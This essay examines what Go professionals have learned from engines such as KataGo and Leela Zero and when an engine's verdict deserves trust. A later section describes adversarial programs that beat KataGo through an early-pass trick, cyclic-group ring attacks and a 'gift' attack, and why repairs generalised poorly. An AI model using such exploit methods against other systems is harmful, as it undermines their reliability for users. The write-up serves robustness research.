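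An unfaithful explanation does the most harm to a player looking for new ideas. Schut and colleagues drew unnamed concept vectors from AlphaZero's own activations. BinProp instead uses named motifs that come from language models, which learned about the games from human writing. Press and Golubev applied BinProp to AlphaGo's move 37 and found three motifs that were true after it but not after KataGo's three highest-ranked alternatives. They compared one eight-move continuation for each candidate and had dozens of motifs to choose from, so a few might differ by chance. If AlphaGo had an idea that no player had thought of, an explanation built from familiar motifs could be entirely true and still leave that idea out.

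## What human players have learned from engines

Most players study with an engine's evaluations alone, without concept vectors or tested motifs, and professional Go players have done so intensively for almost a decade. Go is well suited to measuring the effect because archives record every move of the major professional games of recent decades, and an engine can rate old moves as easily as new ones. Professionals are not allowed to consult an engine during a match, so any improvement in their moves must come from what they learned beforehand.

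South Korean professionals use KataGo more than any other program, according to Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2026). Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that professionals train daily with such programs and copy the programs' suggested moves instead of developing their own style. Researchers and players disagree about how much of this is learning to play better and how much is memorising moves.

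### Korean professionals before and after Leela Zero

Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, collected about 1.36 million moves from matches between Korean professionals from January 2014 to March 2020. For each move, they had the open-source engine Leela Zero choose its own move in the same position and then evaluate both results. They call the difference the human–AI gap:

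Δ = V(position after the engine's move) − V(position after the player's move)

V is the engine's estimate of the player's chance of winning. If the engine's move would give the player a 53% chance and the player's own move gives 49%, the gap is 4 percentage points. If the two moves are the same, the gap is zero. The average gap over all moves was 3.52 points, but the median was only 1.68, so a minority of large mistakes accounts for much of the average.

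The researchers compared three periods. Before March 2016, professionals could study only human games. After AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, they could also study AlphaGo's games, but they had to guess which other moves it had evaluated. From 25 October 2017, they could put any position into Leela Zero and see its candidate moves, a win rate for each, and the predicted continuation. The gap hardly changed during the 19 months after AlphaGo's victory, then fell markedly once Leela Zero was available.

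Something else might have changed in late 2017, so the researchers looked for players who lacked access to the new engines. South Korea requires men to spend 18 to 24 months in the military before they turn 29. Players in service were mostly confined to base, had no powerful computer and could enter at most one tournament a month. Their gap stayed roughly flat, with a statistically significant change in only one month. For the other players, most months after Leela Zero's release showed a significant improvement.

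Soldiers who rarely play produce noisy averages, so a lack of statistically significant months is weak evidence by itself. The researchers say that a direct comparison of the two groups' changes confirmed the result. Military service also deprived players of training partners and study time, but it did so before 2017 too, so it doesn't explain well a difference that appeared only afterwards. The soldiers may still have missed new openings that their colleagues were sharing, though players who picked up those openings would also have been learning from engines, indirectly.

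Shin and colleagues conclude that players learned from the engine's "reasoning processes" and not from its actions. That term overstates what players saw, which was a win rate and a line of play. Players also had much more material in the second period. AlphaGo's published games were few, while a professional could use Leela Zero to check every doubtful move in every game. The study is good evidence that experts can learn from evaluations without explanations if they can choose the positions. It doesn't separate the benefit of seeing the engine's analysis from the benefit of having much more material to study.

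### Move quality since 1950

Two of the same researchers then took a much longer view. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, used KataGo to rate more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021, simulating 10,000 game patterns for each. They turned the gap into a score out of 100, which they call the Decision Quality Index:

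DQI = 100 − (win rate of the engine's move − win rate of the player's move)

In the example above, with win rates of 53% and 49%, the score is 96. A player who plays the engine's move scores 100.

The researchers estimated how quality changed from year to year while allowing for differences between individual players. Quality changed comparatively little for 66 years, then rose sharply after the events of 2016 and 2017. By KataGo's standard, a few years with engines made much more difference than two generations of professional research into the opening. Because players learned from KataGo or similar engines, they would score higher even by copying a mistake that those engines share. This is a small concern in ordinary positions, where the engines are much stronger than any person.

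About 40% of the human moves in this data set matched KataGo's first choice. Digital Watch reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, matches the engine's choices more than 37% of the time. That is lower than the average for professionals going back to 1950, so it does not by itself show that he imitates engines unusually closely. The two figures probably cover different parts of the game or use different settings, and neither is very informative without those details.

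Shin and colleagues also measured novelty. In each game they found the first move that produced a sequence not seen in any earlier game in the database, and subtracted that move's number from 60, the last move they examined. A game whose first new sequence appears at move 10 scores 50. New sequences should appear later as records accumulate, and for decades they did, but after 2016 they started to appear earlier.

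The researchers related novelty to quality with a regression that had terms for the period, whether a move was the novel one, and the combination of the two. The table shows sums of the coefficients, with ordinary moves before the new engines set to zero.

| Type of move | Before the new engines | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | +0.60 |
| First novel move of the game | −0.61 | +0.50 |

Novel moves improved by 1.11 points and ordinary ones by 0.60. But novel moves started out worse and had only roughly caught up by the end, so they still weren't better than ordinary moves on average. They are also rare. If each game has one novel move among the 60 examined, novel moves account for about 3% of the total improvement. Novelty might have helped indirectly, by leading players into positions they handled better. The paper's title suggests a firmer answer about cause and effect than its regression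 can give, and the researchers themselves list the question as open.

### Whether professionals only memorised

A player could score 100 on every move by repeating memorised engine moves. Shin and colleagues accept that memorisation may explain some of the change, and they ran five tests to see whether it could be the full explanation.

1. They left out the 40% of moves that matched KataGo's first choice. The quality of the others still rose after 2016.
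2. They divided the first 60 moves into blocks of ten. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence never seen before, which nobody could have memorised, yet quality also rose from move 21 to move 50.
3. They looked at replies to an opponent's first departure from KataGo's preferred sequence. A player reciting that sequence would be lost at this point, but the replies had improved too.
4. They repeated the novelty measurement using only novel moves that differed from KataGo's choice. Novelty still increased.
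5. They added 600,000 moves from games between engines to the database, dated just before the new engines arrived, so that a move copied from such a game would no longer count as new. The trend hardly changed.

tuesdaybornwhale, a competitive Go player, finds none of this convincing, because the tests treat memorisation as if players learned whole-board positions instead of joseki. Early in the game, the corners have little to do with each other. One of tuesdaybornwhale's own practice games became new at move 7 when compared with a database of 80,000 games. At move 36, neither player had yet made a move that wasn't memorised for its part of the board. In a typical tournament game, tuesdaybornwhale makes no more than five to ten real decisions before move 60.

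This is a strong objection. If a professional knows only ten joseki, the four corners allow 10,000 combinations, not counting the different orders in which play can move between corners. The 600,000 engine moves in the fifth test amount to about 10,000 games of 60 moves, which would contain only a small share of the whole-board sequences that two players could assemble entirely from memory.

The tests that exclude the engine's first choice have a similar weakness, because players can memorise other good moves too. According to tuesdaybornwhale, there are almost always more than ten nearly equal moves early in the game, and experts know many of them. A player who replaces a joseki move that lowered their win rate by 4 percentage points with a memorised one that lowers it by 0.3 has improved by 3.7 points without matching KataGo's first choice. An opponent who departs from KataGo's first choice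 has probably played one of these other good moves, and the player may have memorised the reply.

The papers don't support the second part of the critique, that professionals improved only up to move 60, before the important part of the game begins. The 2021 study counted each player's moves separately and found improvement over each player's first 50 moves, or until about move 100 of the game. It found none from a player's 51st move to the 140th. The 2023 study counted both players' moves together and stopped at move 60, so it can't show what happened later. It found gains only up to move 50, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier result. The two studies used different players, periods and engines, any of which might explain the discrepancy.

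The difference in counting also explains a result that puzzled tuesdaybornwhale. The 2021 study found the largest gap between players and engine at moves 31 to 60, but a Go player would expect the hardest decisions to come later. If both players' moves are counted, these are roughly moves 61 to 120, the middle game. If professionals did improve as far as move 100, memorised corner sequences are unlikely to explain all of the improvement, because the fighting has usually spread well beyond the corners by then.

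tuesdaybornwhale had proposed another explanation for the same puzzle, and it remains a fair criticism of the measure. Win rate exaggerates mistakes in close games. On an empty board, tuesdaybornwhale's engine gives White a 60% win rate with a komi of 7.5 and 44% with a komi of 6.5, so one point changes the win rate by 16 percentage points. Losing that point divides White's odds of winning by about 1.9. If the same factor applied to a player at 10%, losing a point would lower the win rate to 5.5%, a drop of only 4.5 percentage points. The factor changes during a real game, but a mistake of a given size generally lowers the win rate less once one side is well ahead. Games tend to become lopsided as they go on, so the measure gives early mistakes more weight.

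As tuesdaybornwhale says, this matters less when comparing the same stage of the game in different years. But it weakens the claim that professionals haven't improved in the later stages. In a lopsided game, a player could lose far fewer points than before with hardly any effect on the win rate. And if better openings now leave games closer at move 100, each lost point lowers the win rate more than it used to, so win-rate losses could stay flat even if players have improved. Researchers could check this by measuring losses in points.

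A fair test of memorisation would examine each corner separately. It would find moves whose local surroundings had not appeared in earlier human or engine games, and check whether those moves had improved. Joseki learned from engines probably explain much of the improvement in the opening, but nobody can say how much without such a test. Both sides of the dispute have less evidence about the middle game than they suggest.

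### Who gains the most

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, looked at which professionals improved. They compared 749,190 moves by 1,241 players in major games from 2015 to 2019 with an engine's best move. They split the moves at the 2017 release of Leela, which they describe as the first publicly available program far stronger than any professional. Before the release, professionals lost an average of 2.47 percentage points of win rate per move. Afterwards, the loss shrank by about 0.76 points, or roughly 30%.

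The gain came mainly from avoiding serious mistakes. Players made fewer moves that lowered their win rate by ten percentage points or more, and their worst mistake in each game became smaller. They also chose the engine's suggested moves more often. The sample averages exactly 30 moves per game, and the effect was largest early in the game, so the argument about joseki applies here too.

Younger players improved more than older ones. Choi and colleagues attribute this to younger players being more open to the new programs and better able to use them. They cite earlier research in which older professionals were more reluctant to trust an algorithm. Younger professionals may also study for more hours or find long sequences easier to memorise. Players at every level benefited, but less skilled players gained more.

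According to extracts Graham posted on a forum from the article *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think*, engines have narrowed the gap between players by helping everyone perfect their opening moves. The extracts also report that women, long the underdogs in professional Go, have benefited a great deal from training with engines.

The comparable evidence from chess is older. Players in Western Europe could buy chess computers from 1977, while Soviet players had to wait until 1989. Gaessler and Piezunka used this delay to compare players with and without access, which gave them something close to a control group, which most of the Go studies lack. According to Choi and colleagues' summary of the results, the players who benefited had started out weaker and had few opportunities to train. Chess computers were then worse than the best players and served mainly as practice opponents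 for people who had nobody suitable to play. A modern engine can also identify a champion's mistakes, which may be why Choi and colleagues found gains at every level.

All these figures describe competitive players, most of them professionals, who had trained for years before they saw an engine's win rate. Amateurs' own reports are a poor substitute for data about amateurs. An acquaintance of tuesdaybornwhale reached the highest rank on a Go server and explained in detail how studying with AI had made this possible. tuesdaybornwhale checked the games and found that the acquaintance had clearly cheated with an engine in every one.

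### Fewer opening patterns

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, examined joseki in nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021. They recorded the first eight alternating moves in the corner where the players first fought, and calculated each pattern's share for every year. The five most popular patterns from before 2017 quickly fell out of use. The most popular pattern of the later period had almost never appeared before, and soon reached a share of 18.7%. A good joseki leaves both players with about the same chance of winning, and the new patterns do this better than the old ones by the engine's estimates.

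Professionals also settled on far fewer patterns. For 15 years the four most common had made up 8–13% of the total, and after the release of Leela their share rose as high as 37%. Choi and colleagues also used a measure that takes account of every pattern:

H = Σ sᵢ²

Here sᵢ is the share of pattern i. If n patterns were equally common, H would be 1/n. H rose from around 0.005 to 0.05, which is like going from 200 equally common patterns to 20.

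This is compatible with the finding that play became more novel after 2016, because the 2023 study compared each whole-board sequence with all earlier games, while Choi and colleagues compared corners with other corners from the same year. If professionals all switch to the same few new joseki, their games will diverge from earlier games sooner and resemble each other more.

The result also fits the memorisation argument, since twenty patterns are easier to memorise than two hundred. Choi and colleagues found that professionals now play these sequences faster and save the time for later in the game, when preparation helps less. This may be a sensible way to use an engine, because a player who no longer has to work out a corner at the board can think longer about the middle game.

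The strongest players changed the most. In 2021, the ten most common patterns made up 66.8% of those used by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% of those used by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues argue that because the engine doesn't explain its moves, only very strong players can grasp why a pattern works and how to continue from it. Their figures don't establish this, because they measure how often professionals play a pattern, and a professional can play one correctly without knowing why it works. The top tenth may have adopted the patterns sooner because they study more. The result is consistent with the larger gains in move quality among less skilled players, who had more mistakes to remove.

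However, Nam Chi-hyung, a Go professor at Myongji University, says in an extract that Graham quotes that the best players "haven't yet been able to deduce the general principles behind AI moves". This is one expert's opinion, but it is compatible with all the studies above, because none of them asked players to explain anything.

Convergence on a few openings isn't new in Go. In the preprint *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) studied how opening moves changed across over 118,000 professional games spanning more than four centuries. Beheim describes a surge of new openings in the early twentieth century, a decline in variety during the Cold War, and faster change again with the arrival of the internet and engines. Beheim also found that variety first rises and then falls as the number of players grows. Compared with this longer record, the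 years from 2003 to 2016 are a rather short baseline, and the loss of diversity since then may not be permanent.

It is also unclear how much the loss matters. If professionals gave up a joseki because it was bad for one side, they know more than before, even though they play fewer patterns. The loss would matter more if they had stopped considering patterns that an engine rates half a percentage point lower but that suit a particular player better. Choi and colleagues think players now follow the engine's numbers over such preferences, at least in the opening.

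### Tension across the whole board

Joseki affect mainly the start of a game. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, studied the first 200 moves of top professional games from 1980 to 2026. They wanted to know how far the unsettled parts of a board depend on each other. If they depend on each other strongly, one move can affect several fights at once, and a player can't deal with them one at a time. The researchers call this strategic tension and calculate it in four steps:

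1. From KataGo's ownership map, they identify zones that either side might still win. These zones and the groups of stones are the nodes of a network.
2. They add a stone at a random empty point and record how the predicted ownership changes around each node. They repeat this many times.
3. They link two groups, or a group and a zone, more strongly if their ownership tends to change together, in either direction. The strength also depends on the distance between them, on the groups' liberties and on the size of the zone.
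4. They take the largest eigenvalue of the table of link strengths, λ₁, as the tension.

The eigenvalue λ₁ indicates how strongly a disturbance can spread through the network. It is w for two nodes joined by a link of strength w, and 2w for three nodes all joined to one another by links of that strength.

Tension in professional games was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007. It began to rise after 2008, peaked in 2016–2019, and then settled at a higher level than before. A straight line through the four-year averages accounts for 64% of their variation (p = 0.002), but there are only 12 averages, each from about 150 games. The trend confirms that tension rose over the period as a whole, but it doesn't show how much of the rise AlphaGo caused.

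The early start casts doubt on the claim in the paper's title. Cerioli and colleagues note that 2008 coincides with early programs that used Monte Carlo tree search, such as Crazy Stone, but these were still far weaker than professionals, who had little reason to imitate them. The sample mixes Japanese title matches with international tournaments, so changes in the players or the mix of events might also have contributed.

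Higher tension isn't a sign of better play, either. Among human players, it falls steadily from beginners to masters, and random moves produce more of it than professionals' moves do. To distinguish the tension in beginners' games from that in masters' games, the researchers also plotted the average distance between successive moves and the number of captured stones. On this plot, modern professionals are close to the engines and far from both beginners and random play.

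Cerioli and colleagues interpret this as whole-board coordination learned from engines, but some of their other measurements suggest that part of the rise may simply come from more fighting. The professionals' shift towards the engines on the plot comes mainly from an increase in captures. Modern professionals also play slightly closer to the previous move, and more often in contact with enemy stones, than professionals did before 2016. Captures and close contact are what raise tension in beginners' games. Some of the joseki that engines introduced are also long, complicated fights, and a professional could reach a tense position by following one from memory.

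In balanced positions, human error rates rise through the late middle game as fights accumulate, while engines' stay low. So although professionals now enter complicated positions more often, they still handle them less well than engines do.

### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

Shin's two-stone match against KataGo in July 2026 marked the tenth anniversary of AlphaGo's match with Lee. He lost the first game, then won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. According to The Korea Times, many experts said beforehand that even one win would be a success, and some analysts thought a top player might need six stones.

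The second game has examples of both kinds of learning that the researchers argue about. Shin played the opening, a joseki of more than 50 moves, from memory. He had planned to avoid fighting as much as possible, but a close battle developed in the centre, and he had to choose between connecting his stones and cutting through a large white group. He cut with his 102nd move. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that fighting meant more uncertainty and a lower win probability by KataGo's calculations.

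He could not have memorised that position, and he could explain the decision. He had checked the clock and seen that he had time to spare, and he said he would not have cut otherwise. An engine's evaluation doesn't account for a player's tiredness or remaining time. The cut secured his advantage, so a human reason led to a good move that he might have rejected based on KataGo's evaluation.

The scores are a rough measure of how well he played. He started about 18 points ahead and won by 4.5, so he gave up around 13.5 points over his 145 or so moves, less than a tenth of a point per move. In the third game he gave up about 7 points, and his win rate never fell below 95%. It had started at 99%, but an engine's win rate is an estimate for two players as strong as the engine, and he had lost the first game with the same two-stone handicap.

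Park Jung-sang, a professional who commentated on the match, credits the result to ten years of training with engines. He said even a three-stone handicap would have been difficult without it. He may be right, but no professional of 2016 played KataGo with two stones, so there is nothing to compare the result with. Shin said he couldn't confidently claim that he would beat KataGo consistently at this handicap. Three games are too few to tell, because a player with a 40% chance of winning each game would still win a best-of-three match about 35% of the time.

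The result also depends on how the organisers configured KataGo. The program has optional settings for handicap games that make it play as though its opponent searches less deeply, so it tries harder to create complications when behind. Turning these settings down would make it an easier opponent for someone protecting a large lead. Neither newspaper describes the settings. Shin felt that KataGo was "too perfect" and didn't take desperate risks even when losing, and it might play that way with those settings low or switched off.

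He had also spent months studying KataGo before the match, so some of what he learned may have been specific to it and less useful against a person.

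## When an engine's verdict deserves belief

A professional who adopts a new joseki because KataGo rates it half a point higher has no argument for why it is better. Believing that it is better may still be reasonable, because people also rely on thermometer readings and medical diagnoses without understanding how they are produced. Philosophers disagree about what makes such reliance reasonable. Some appeal to the source's track record, while others compare the source to an expert giving testimony or to a measuring instrument.

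### Track record

Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, even if the believer can't say why the process works. In the philosopher Alvin Goldman's example, a good cup of espresso from a reliable machine makes it likely that the next cup will be good too, but a lucky cup from a bad machine doesn't.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, applied this to computer simulations with far too many steps for anyone to check. They call their version computational reliabilism:

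If S's belief that p results from m, then S is justified in believing p.

Here S is a person, p is a statement about the computer's results, and m is a reliable simulation. Ordinary reliabilism stops there. Durán and Formanek add that anyone who calls m reliable needs reasons for saying so, and that those reasons must come from reliable methods too. They name four sources:

- Verification and validation: the program computes what its designers intended, and its results match the world.
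- Robustness analysis: models with different structures give the same result.
- A history of successes and failures with similar methods.
- Expert judgement, which they consider weak by itself.

*Beyond transparency* (Durán 2025) extends the account to machine learning. A game engine meets some of the account's demands very well. KataGo's results against strong opponents are validation that few scientific models can match. But winning games shows only that the engine plays better than its opponents. A wrong evaluation doesn't affect the result if the opponent doesn't know how to exploit it, so the record is weaker evidence for any single verdict.

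A Go network's output is harder to verify than a weather simulation's. Programmers can compare the simulation with the equations it should solve, but nobody has a formula for what a Go network should output outside solved positions. Expert judgement helps least when the engine has found something new. AlphaGo's move 37, for example, looked like a mistake by the standards of 2016.

An engine's track record is also evidence only about positions like those in it. Suppose someone checks n positions and finds no error. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once p exceeds roughly 3/n. After 3,000 correct verdicts, one could be fairly confident that the error rate is below 0.1%. This estimate applies to further positions drawn the same way, but not to positions an opponent has chosen because the engine gets them wrong.

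### Expert or instrument

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) describes two views of what makes someone an authority. The first requires an authority to hold beliefs and be able to communicate reasons for them, which rules out KataGo. The second requires only that an authority be in a better position to provide reliable information, and KataGo easily qualifies.

Billy Wheeler argues, in a paper summarised in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), that testimony also rests on social trust and that people don't strictly blame an instrument for getting things wrong. He thinks some robots can earn social trust, but it is hard to see how a Go engine could. A teacher can also warn a student that a position is unfamiliar, but a 99% win estimate from KataGo looks the same in a common opening and in a position unlike anything it has trained on. Lange similarly says that AI systems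 in general show no hesitation or self-doubt when they are wrong.

If KataGo counts as an authority, a player has to decide how much weight to give it. Some philosophers hold that an authority's verdict should replace one's own reasons entirely. Suppose a club player and the engine disagree in 100 positions, and the engine is right in 99. A player who always follows the engine gets 99 right, while one who follows their own opinion in ten of these positions, chosen at random, can expect to get only about 89 right.

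Lange accepts that users should normally defer to the system but thinks their own reasons should still count. He would not defer, or would reconsider deferring, in four situations: the question lies outside the area where the system has proved reliable, the system has known recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has evidence that probably played no part in the system's verdict. All four can arise in Go. The arithmetic above doesn't count against this policy, because it applies to a player who picks the ten exceptions at random.

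We can judge an engine's reliability as we would an instrument's, without deciding whether the engine has beliefs. To trust a thermometer, we only need to know that someone has calibrated it against known temperatures and over what range it works. A win rate can be calibrated in a similar way. Among positions that KataGo rates at 70%, the favoured side should win about 70% of games between two copies of the engine.

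A well-calibrated engine can still have a serious fault. If one in every 1,000 positions rated at 99% contained a misjudged group that would lose the game, the favoured side would still win about 98.9% of the time. Treating an engine's verdict as an instrument reading still makes more sense than treating it as testimony, because it directs attention to the range of positions in which the readings are accurate. A thermometer's maker can print its range on the side, but nobody knows KataGo's full range.

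### Using a verdict as a lead

A player can also use an engine's verdict without basing any belief on it. Duede (2022) argues in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* that opacity is a problem mainly when people treat an opaque output as a finding, which needs justification, rather than as a guide to something they then justify by other means.

One of his examples comes from the mathematics of knots, which are closed loops in space. Mathematicians suspected a connection between a knot's geometric properties and an algebraic quantity called its signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They then measured which geometric properties affected its predictions most, and used the three that stood out to formulate a conjecture. A proof of the conjecture would not depend on how the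 network worked or how accurate it was.

The student in the earlier ladder example used KataGo in much the same way, and ended up with a belief based on the failed ladder rather than the engine's score. When an engine rates one quiet move 0.2 points above another, the player usually can't find a similar reason for the difference, and has to accept it as a finding or ignore it.

Work on a famous Go problem combined the two uses. Problem 120 of *Igo Hatsuyōron*, an early eighteenth-century Japanese collection, is a whole-board position that players have analysed for centuries. In the Go Magic interview, Wu says that an ordinary Go engine is "basically hopeless" at it, because more than a dozen stones are one move from capture but capturing them would be a mistake. He trained a version of KataGo on this position alone, and within a week it was finding new moves. Volunteers continued the training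 for months, proposing their own ideas and using KataGo to look for flaws in them. Wu thinks that for a while people and engine together did slightly better than either alone. The check was only partly independent, though, because the volunteers tested their ideas with the program that had inspired many of them.

Duede says that past accuracy typically falls short of what scientific disciplines require. That standard is demanding for a game, and a player with ten minutes left doesn't need to meet it. An engine's preference is often the best evidence available, and a wrong choice loses a game at most. A less visible risk is that people who use an engine to decide what to investigate may never examine a good idea that it ranks low.

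### How a weak program beat KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues looked for positions that KataGo misjudges (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). They trained a second program in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The program learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This trained it to beat KataGo in particular rather than to play Go well.

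The program's first successful trick was to get KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules that KataGo used, even surrounded stones count if they are still on the board. The program took one corner and left stray stones in KataGo's territory. KataGo passed when it appeared to have won, and the program passed too, ending the game. With the stray stones counted, KataGo lost. The trick won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. According to *Champion Model Is No Go*, someone who had never played Go before the project could beat this program, but couldn't beat KataGo by copying the program.

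Most players would call this a technicality, since people would agree to remove the dead stones. Wang and colleagues blocked it with a rule that kept KataGo from passing too early, and the attacking program then lost all 1,000 of its test games. They then repeated the training against the patched KataGo.

The new program exploits cyclic groups, chains of stones that close into a ring. It lets KataGo surround a small group of the program's stones, then surrounds KataGo's ring from the outside. KataGo plays elsewhere, as if the ring were safe, until the program captures it. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

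Wu explains that the usual test for false eyes can fail in a ring. A group with two eyes is safe, but some eyes are false, because the opponent can threaten part of the surrounding chain and force its owner to fill the eye. Players recognise most false eyes by checking whether the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonally next to the eye. In a ring, however, the stones on either side of the eye also connect around the ring, so the opponent can't capture them separately. Two apparently false eyes can keep such a group alive, a shape known as the two-headed dragon. Wu thinks the network has learned rules that work for ordinary groups and wrongly applies them to rings. People make the same mistake at first, but usually learn the exception from a few examples.

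The ring attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than any person at that setting, yet amateurs could beat the attacking program. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the program's game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He could also win after giving the bot nine handicap stones.

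KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals studied with it. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before. KataGo had built an impressive track record over several years of use by experts, yet they had not found a mistake that an amateur can understand.

### Attempts to repair the flaw

From December 2022, KataGo's training included a small share of games that started from positions with rings. This worked against the original attack, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version limited to 32 visits. The attacking program won again after further training.

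In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested newer KataGo versions that had received more of this training, as well as two other repairs. One trained an attacker and a defender against each other in turn for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which can combine information from distant parts of the board more directly. The table includes results from both studies.

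| Version under attack | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Final attacker from those rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
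| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The rates don't rank the repairs, because the attackers had different amounts of training. In the gift attack, which doesn't use a ring, KataGo gives away two stones, apparently to take one back. The rules forbid the recapture because it would repeat an earlier board position, and the network's input even marks such forbidden moves.

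The repairs made KataGo harder to beat. The separately trained attack that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, and attackers generally needed more computing power than before. But each defence generalised poorly. To a person, the new rings differed from the old ones only in details such as size or the shape of the stones inside, and were no harder to defend against.

The transformer tested one possible cause. KataGo's network processes the board largely by combining information from neighbouring points, and Wu had suggested that this led it to learn a local method for judging whether a group is alive. The transformer's losses suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play, because an engine that only plays an equal opponent with the same habits may never have to learn what happens to a ring. They haven't ruled out a more general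 fault in deep learning.

In the 2026 interview, Wu says KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of ring positions it used to get wrong, but he still considers the problem fundamentally unsolved. A race between two groups to capture each other can depend on how many liberties each has, which ones they share, the sizes of their eyes, and whether a third group is involved. Even with a lot of extra training on rings, some combination of these factors will be rare enough for the network to fail.

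### KataGo's changing analysis of 9×9 Go

KataGo can also be unreliable in positions that nobody has set up to fool it. Wu wanted to use it to map the best openings on a 9×9 board, a size that people often play. He found that its assessments of lines kept changing, that it kept refuting its own earlier play, and that some evaluations still looked questionable when he explored them by hand.

Wu spent a few months training a network only on 9×9 Go, including positions that KataGo had misjudged, and used it to build an opening book. The book was much better, but a reader who leaves the main lines soon reaches win rates of around 70%, a sign that the engine is still unsure. Wu guesses that the best specialised engines, given millions of playouts per move, probably play 9×9 perfectly most of the time, though nobody can prove it.

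These revisions are a useful warning, because a player can see that the evaluation is unstable and deserves less confidence. There was no such warning in the ring positions for most of the game. Even when an evaluation stays at 99%, the engine may only be repeating the same mistake.

### Checks on a verdict

The easiest way to check an engine's verdict is to let it search longer. Longer search catches tactical oversights, and it lowered the ring attack's success rate from 97.3% at 4,096 visits to 82% at a million and 72% at ten million. The last two figures come from 50 games each, so the difference between them is only five games. At ten million visits, KataGo needed more than an hour per move on a good home computer and still lost most games, because the search relied on the same faulty evaluations.

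Playing the line out replaces the network's judgement with a result a person can see, such as captured stones. Wu noticed many of KataGo's questionable 9×9 evaluations this way. To check a ring of stones, the player would have to continue until the capture and try attacking moves that KataGo doesn't recommend, because its recommended moves are based on the ring being safe. In a quiet position, playing on may not lead to a capture.

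Agreement between two engines is stronger evidence when their errors are unrelated. Suppose each engine is wrong in 1% of positions. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in about one position in 10,000. If half of each engine's errors come from a flaw they share, both will be wrong in about one in 200. For this reason, Durán and Formanek's robustness analysis requires models that differ in structure, and changing a few settings isn't enough.

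The leading Go engines are too similar for their agreement to be strong evidence. The ring attack works against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt. Wang and colleagues' program, which was not trained against Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo, won 6.1% of its games against the first and 3.5% against the second. Those rates are low, but a program that plays worse than an amateur should win almost no games against these engines. People using the method have won much more often. Chess players can compare Stockfish and Leela, which search differently, although Stockfish's training now draws on Leela's evaluations. Disagreement between two engines is more informative than agreement, because at least one of them must be wrong.

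Where a proof exists, it removes the doubt. In chess, tablebases provide proof for the endings they cover. In Go, Wu believes that the largest board with a full proof is 5×5, or possibly 5×6. On 7×7, he had KataGo examine lines people had worked out since the 1990s. It confirmed many of them but found a surprising move that seems to gain Black a point under Japanese rules. He calls the result a strong engine's "probably mostly accurate guess". Most positions that players want to understand are far beyond what can be proved.

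A player can also ask whether the position resembles the games on which the engine trained. A ring, a huge group that the opponent can't safely capture, or a strange composed problem should make the player suspicious of the verdict. This test corresponds to Lange's condition about questions outside the system's proven area. It is hard to apply because people and networks may differ in which positions they treat as similar, as KataGo's failures on slightly altered rings suggest.

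An ordinary argument about the position can be a better guide than any of these. An amateur who counts the liberties of a surrounded ring and sees that it will lose the race is right to believe this, even if KataGo shows 99%. This kind of evidence is why Lange wants people to keep their own reasons. A vague feeling that the engine is wrong is weaker evidence, because in ordinary positions such feelings are usually mistaken.

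### The best move for whom

A correct verdict can still be bad advice, because it assumes two players of about the engine's strength. Suppose move A has a win rate of 60% but requires the player to find six difficult moves in a row, and the player has a 90% chance of finding each. The chance of finding all six is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. If one mistake reduces the win rate to 10%, then the player's real prospects are

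0.53 × 60% + 0.47 × 10% ≈ 37%

Move B, with an engine win rate of 52% and an easy continuation, would be a better choice. The example leaves out the opponent's mistakes, and A could be better if the opponent's replies to it are even harder to find.

How well a move works in practice depends on who has to answer it, and an engine's evaluation doesn't account for that unless someone designs it to. The ring attack is an extreme example. The attacking program's moves are terrible by the standards of good play and lose to amateurs, yet they beat KataGo almost every time. A player can partly correct for this gap in the evaluation by counting the moves in the engine's line that have no good alternative.

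### When the adviser may be wrong or dishonest

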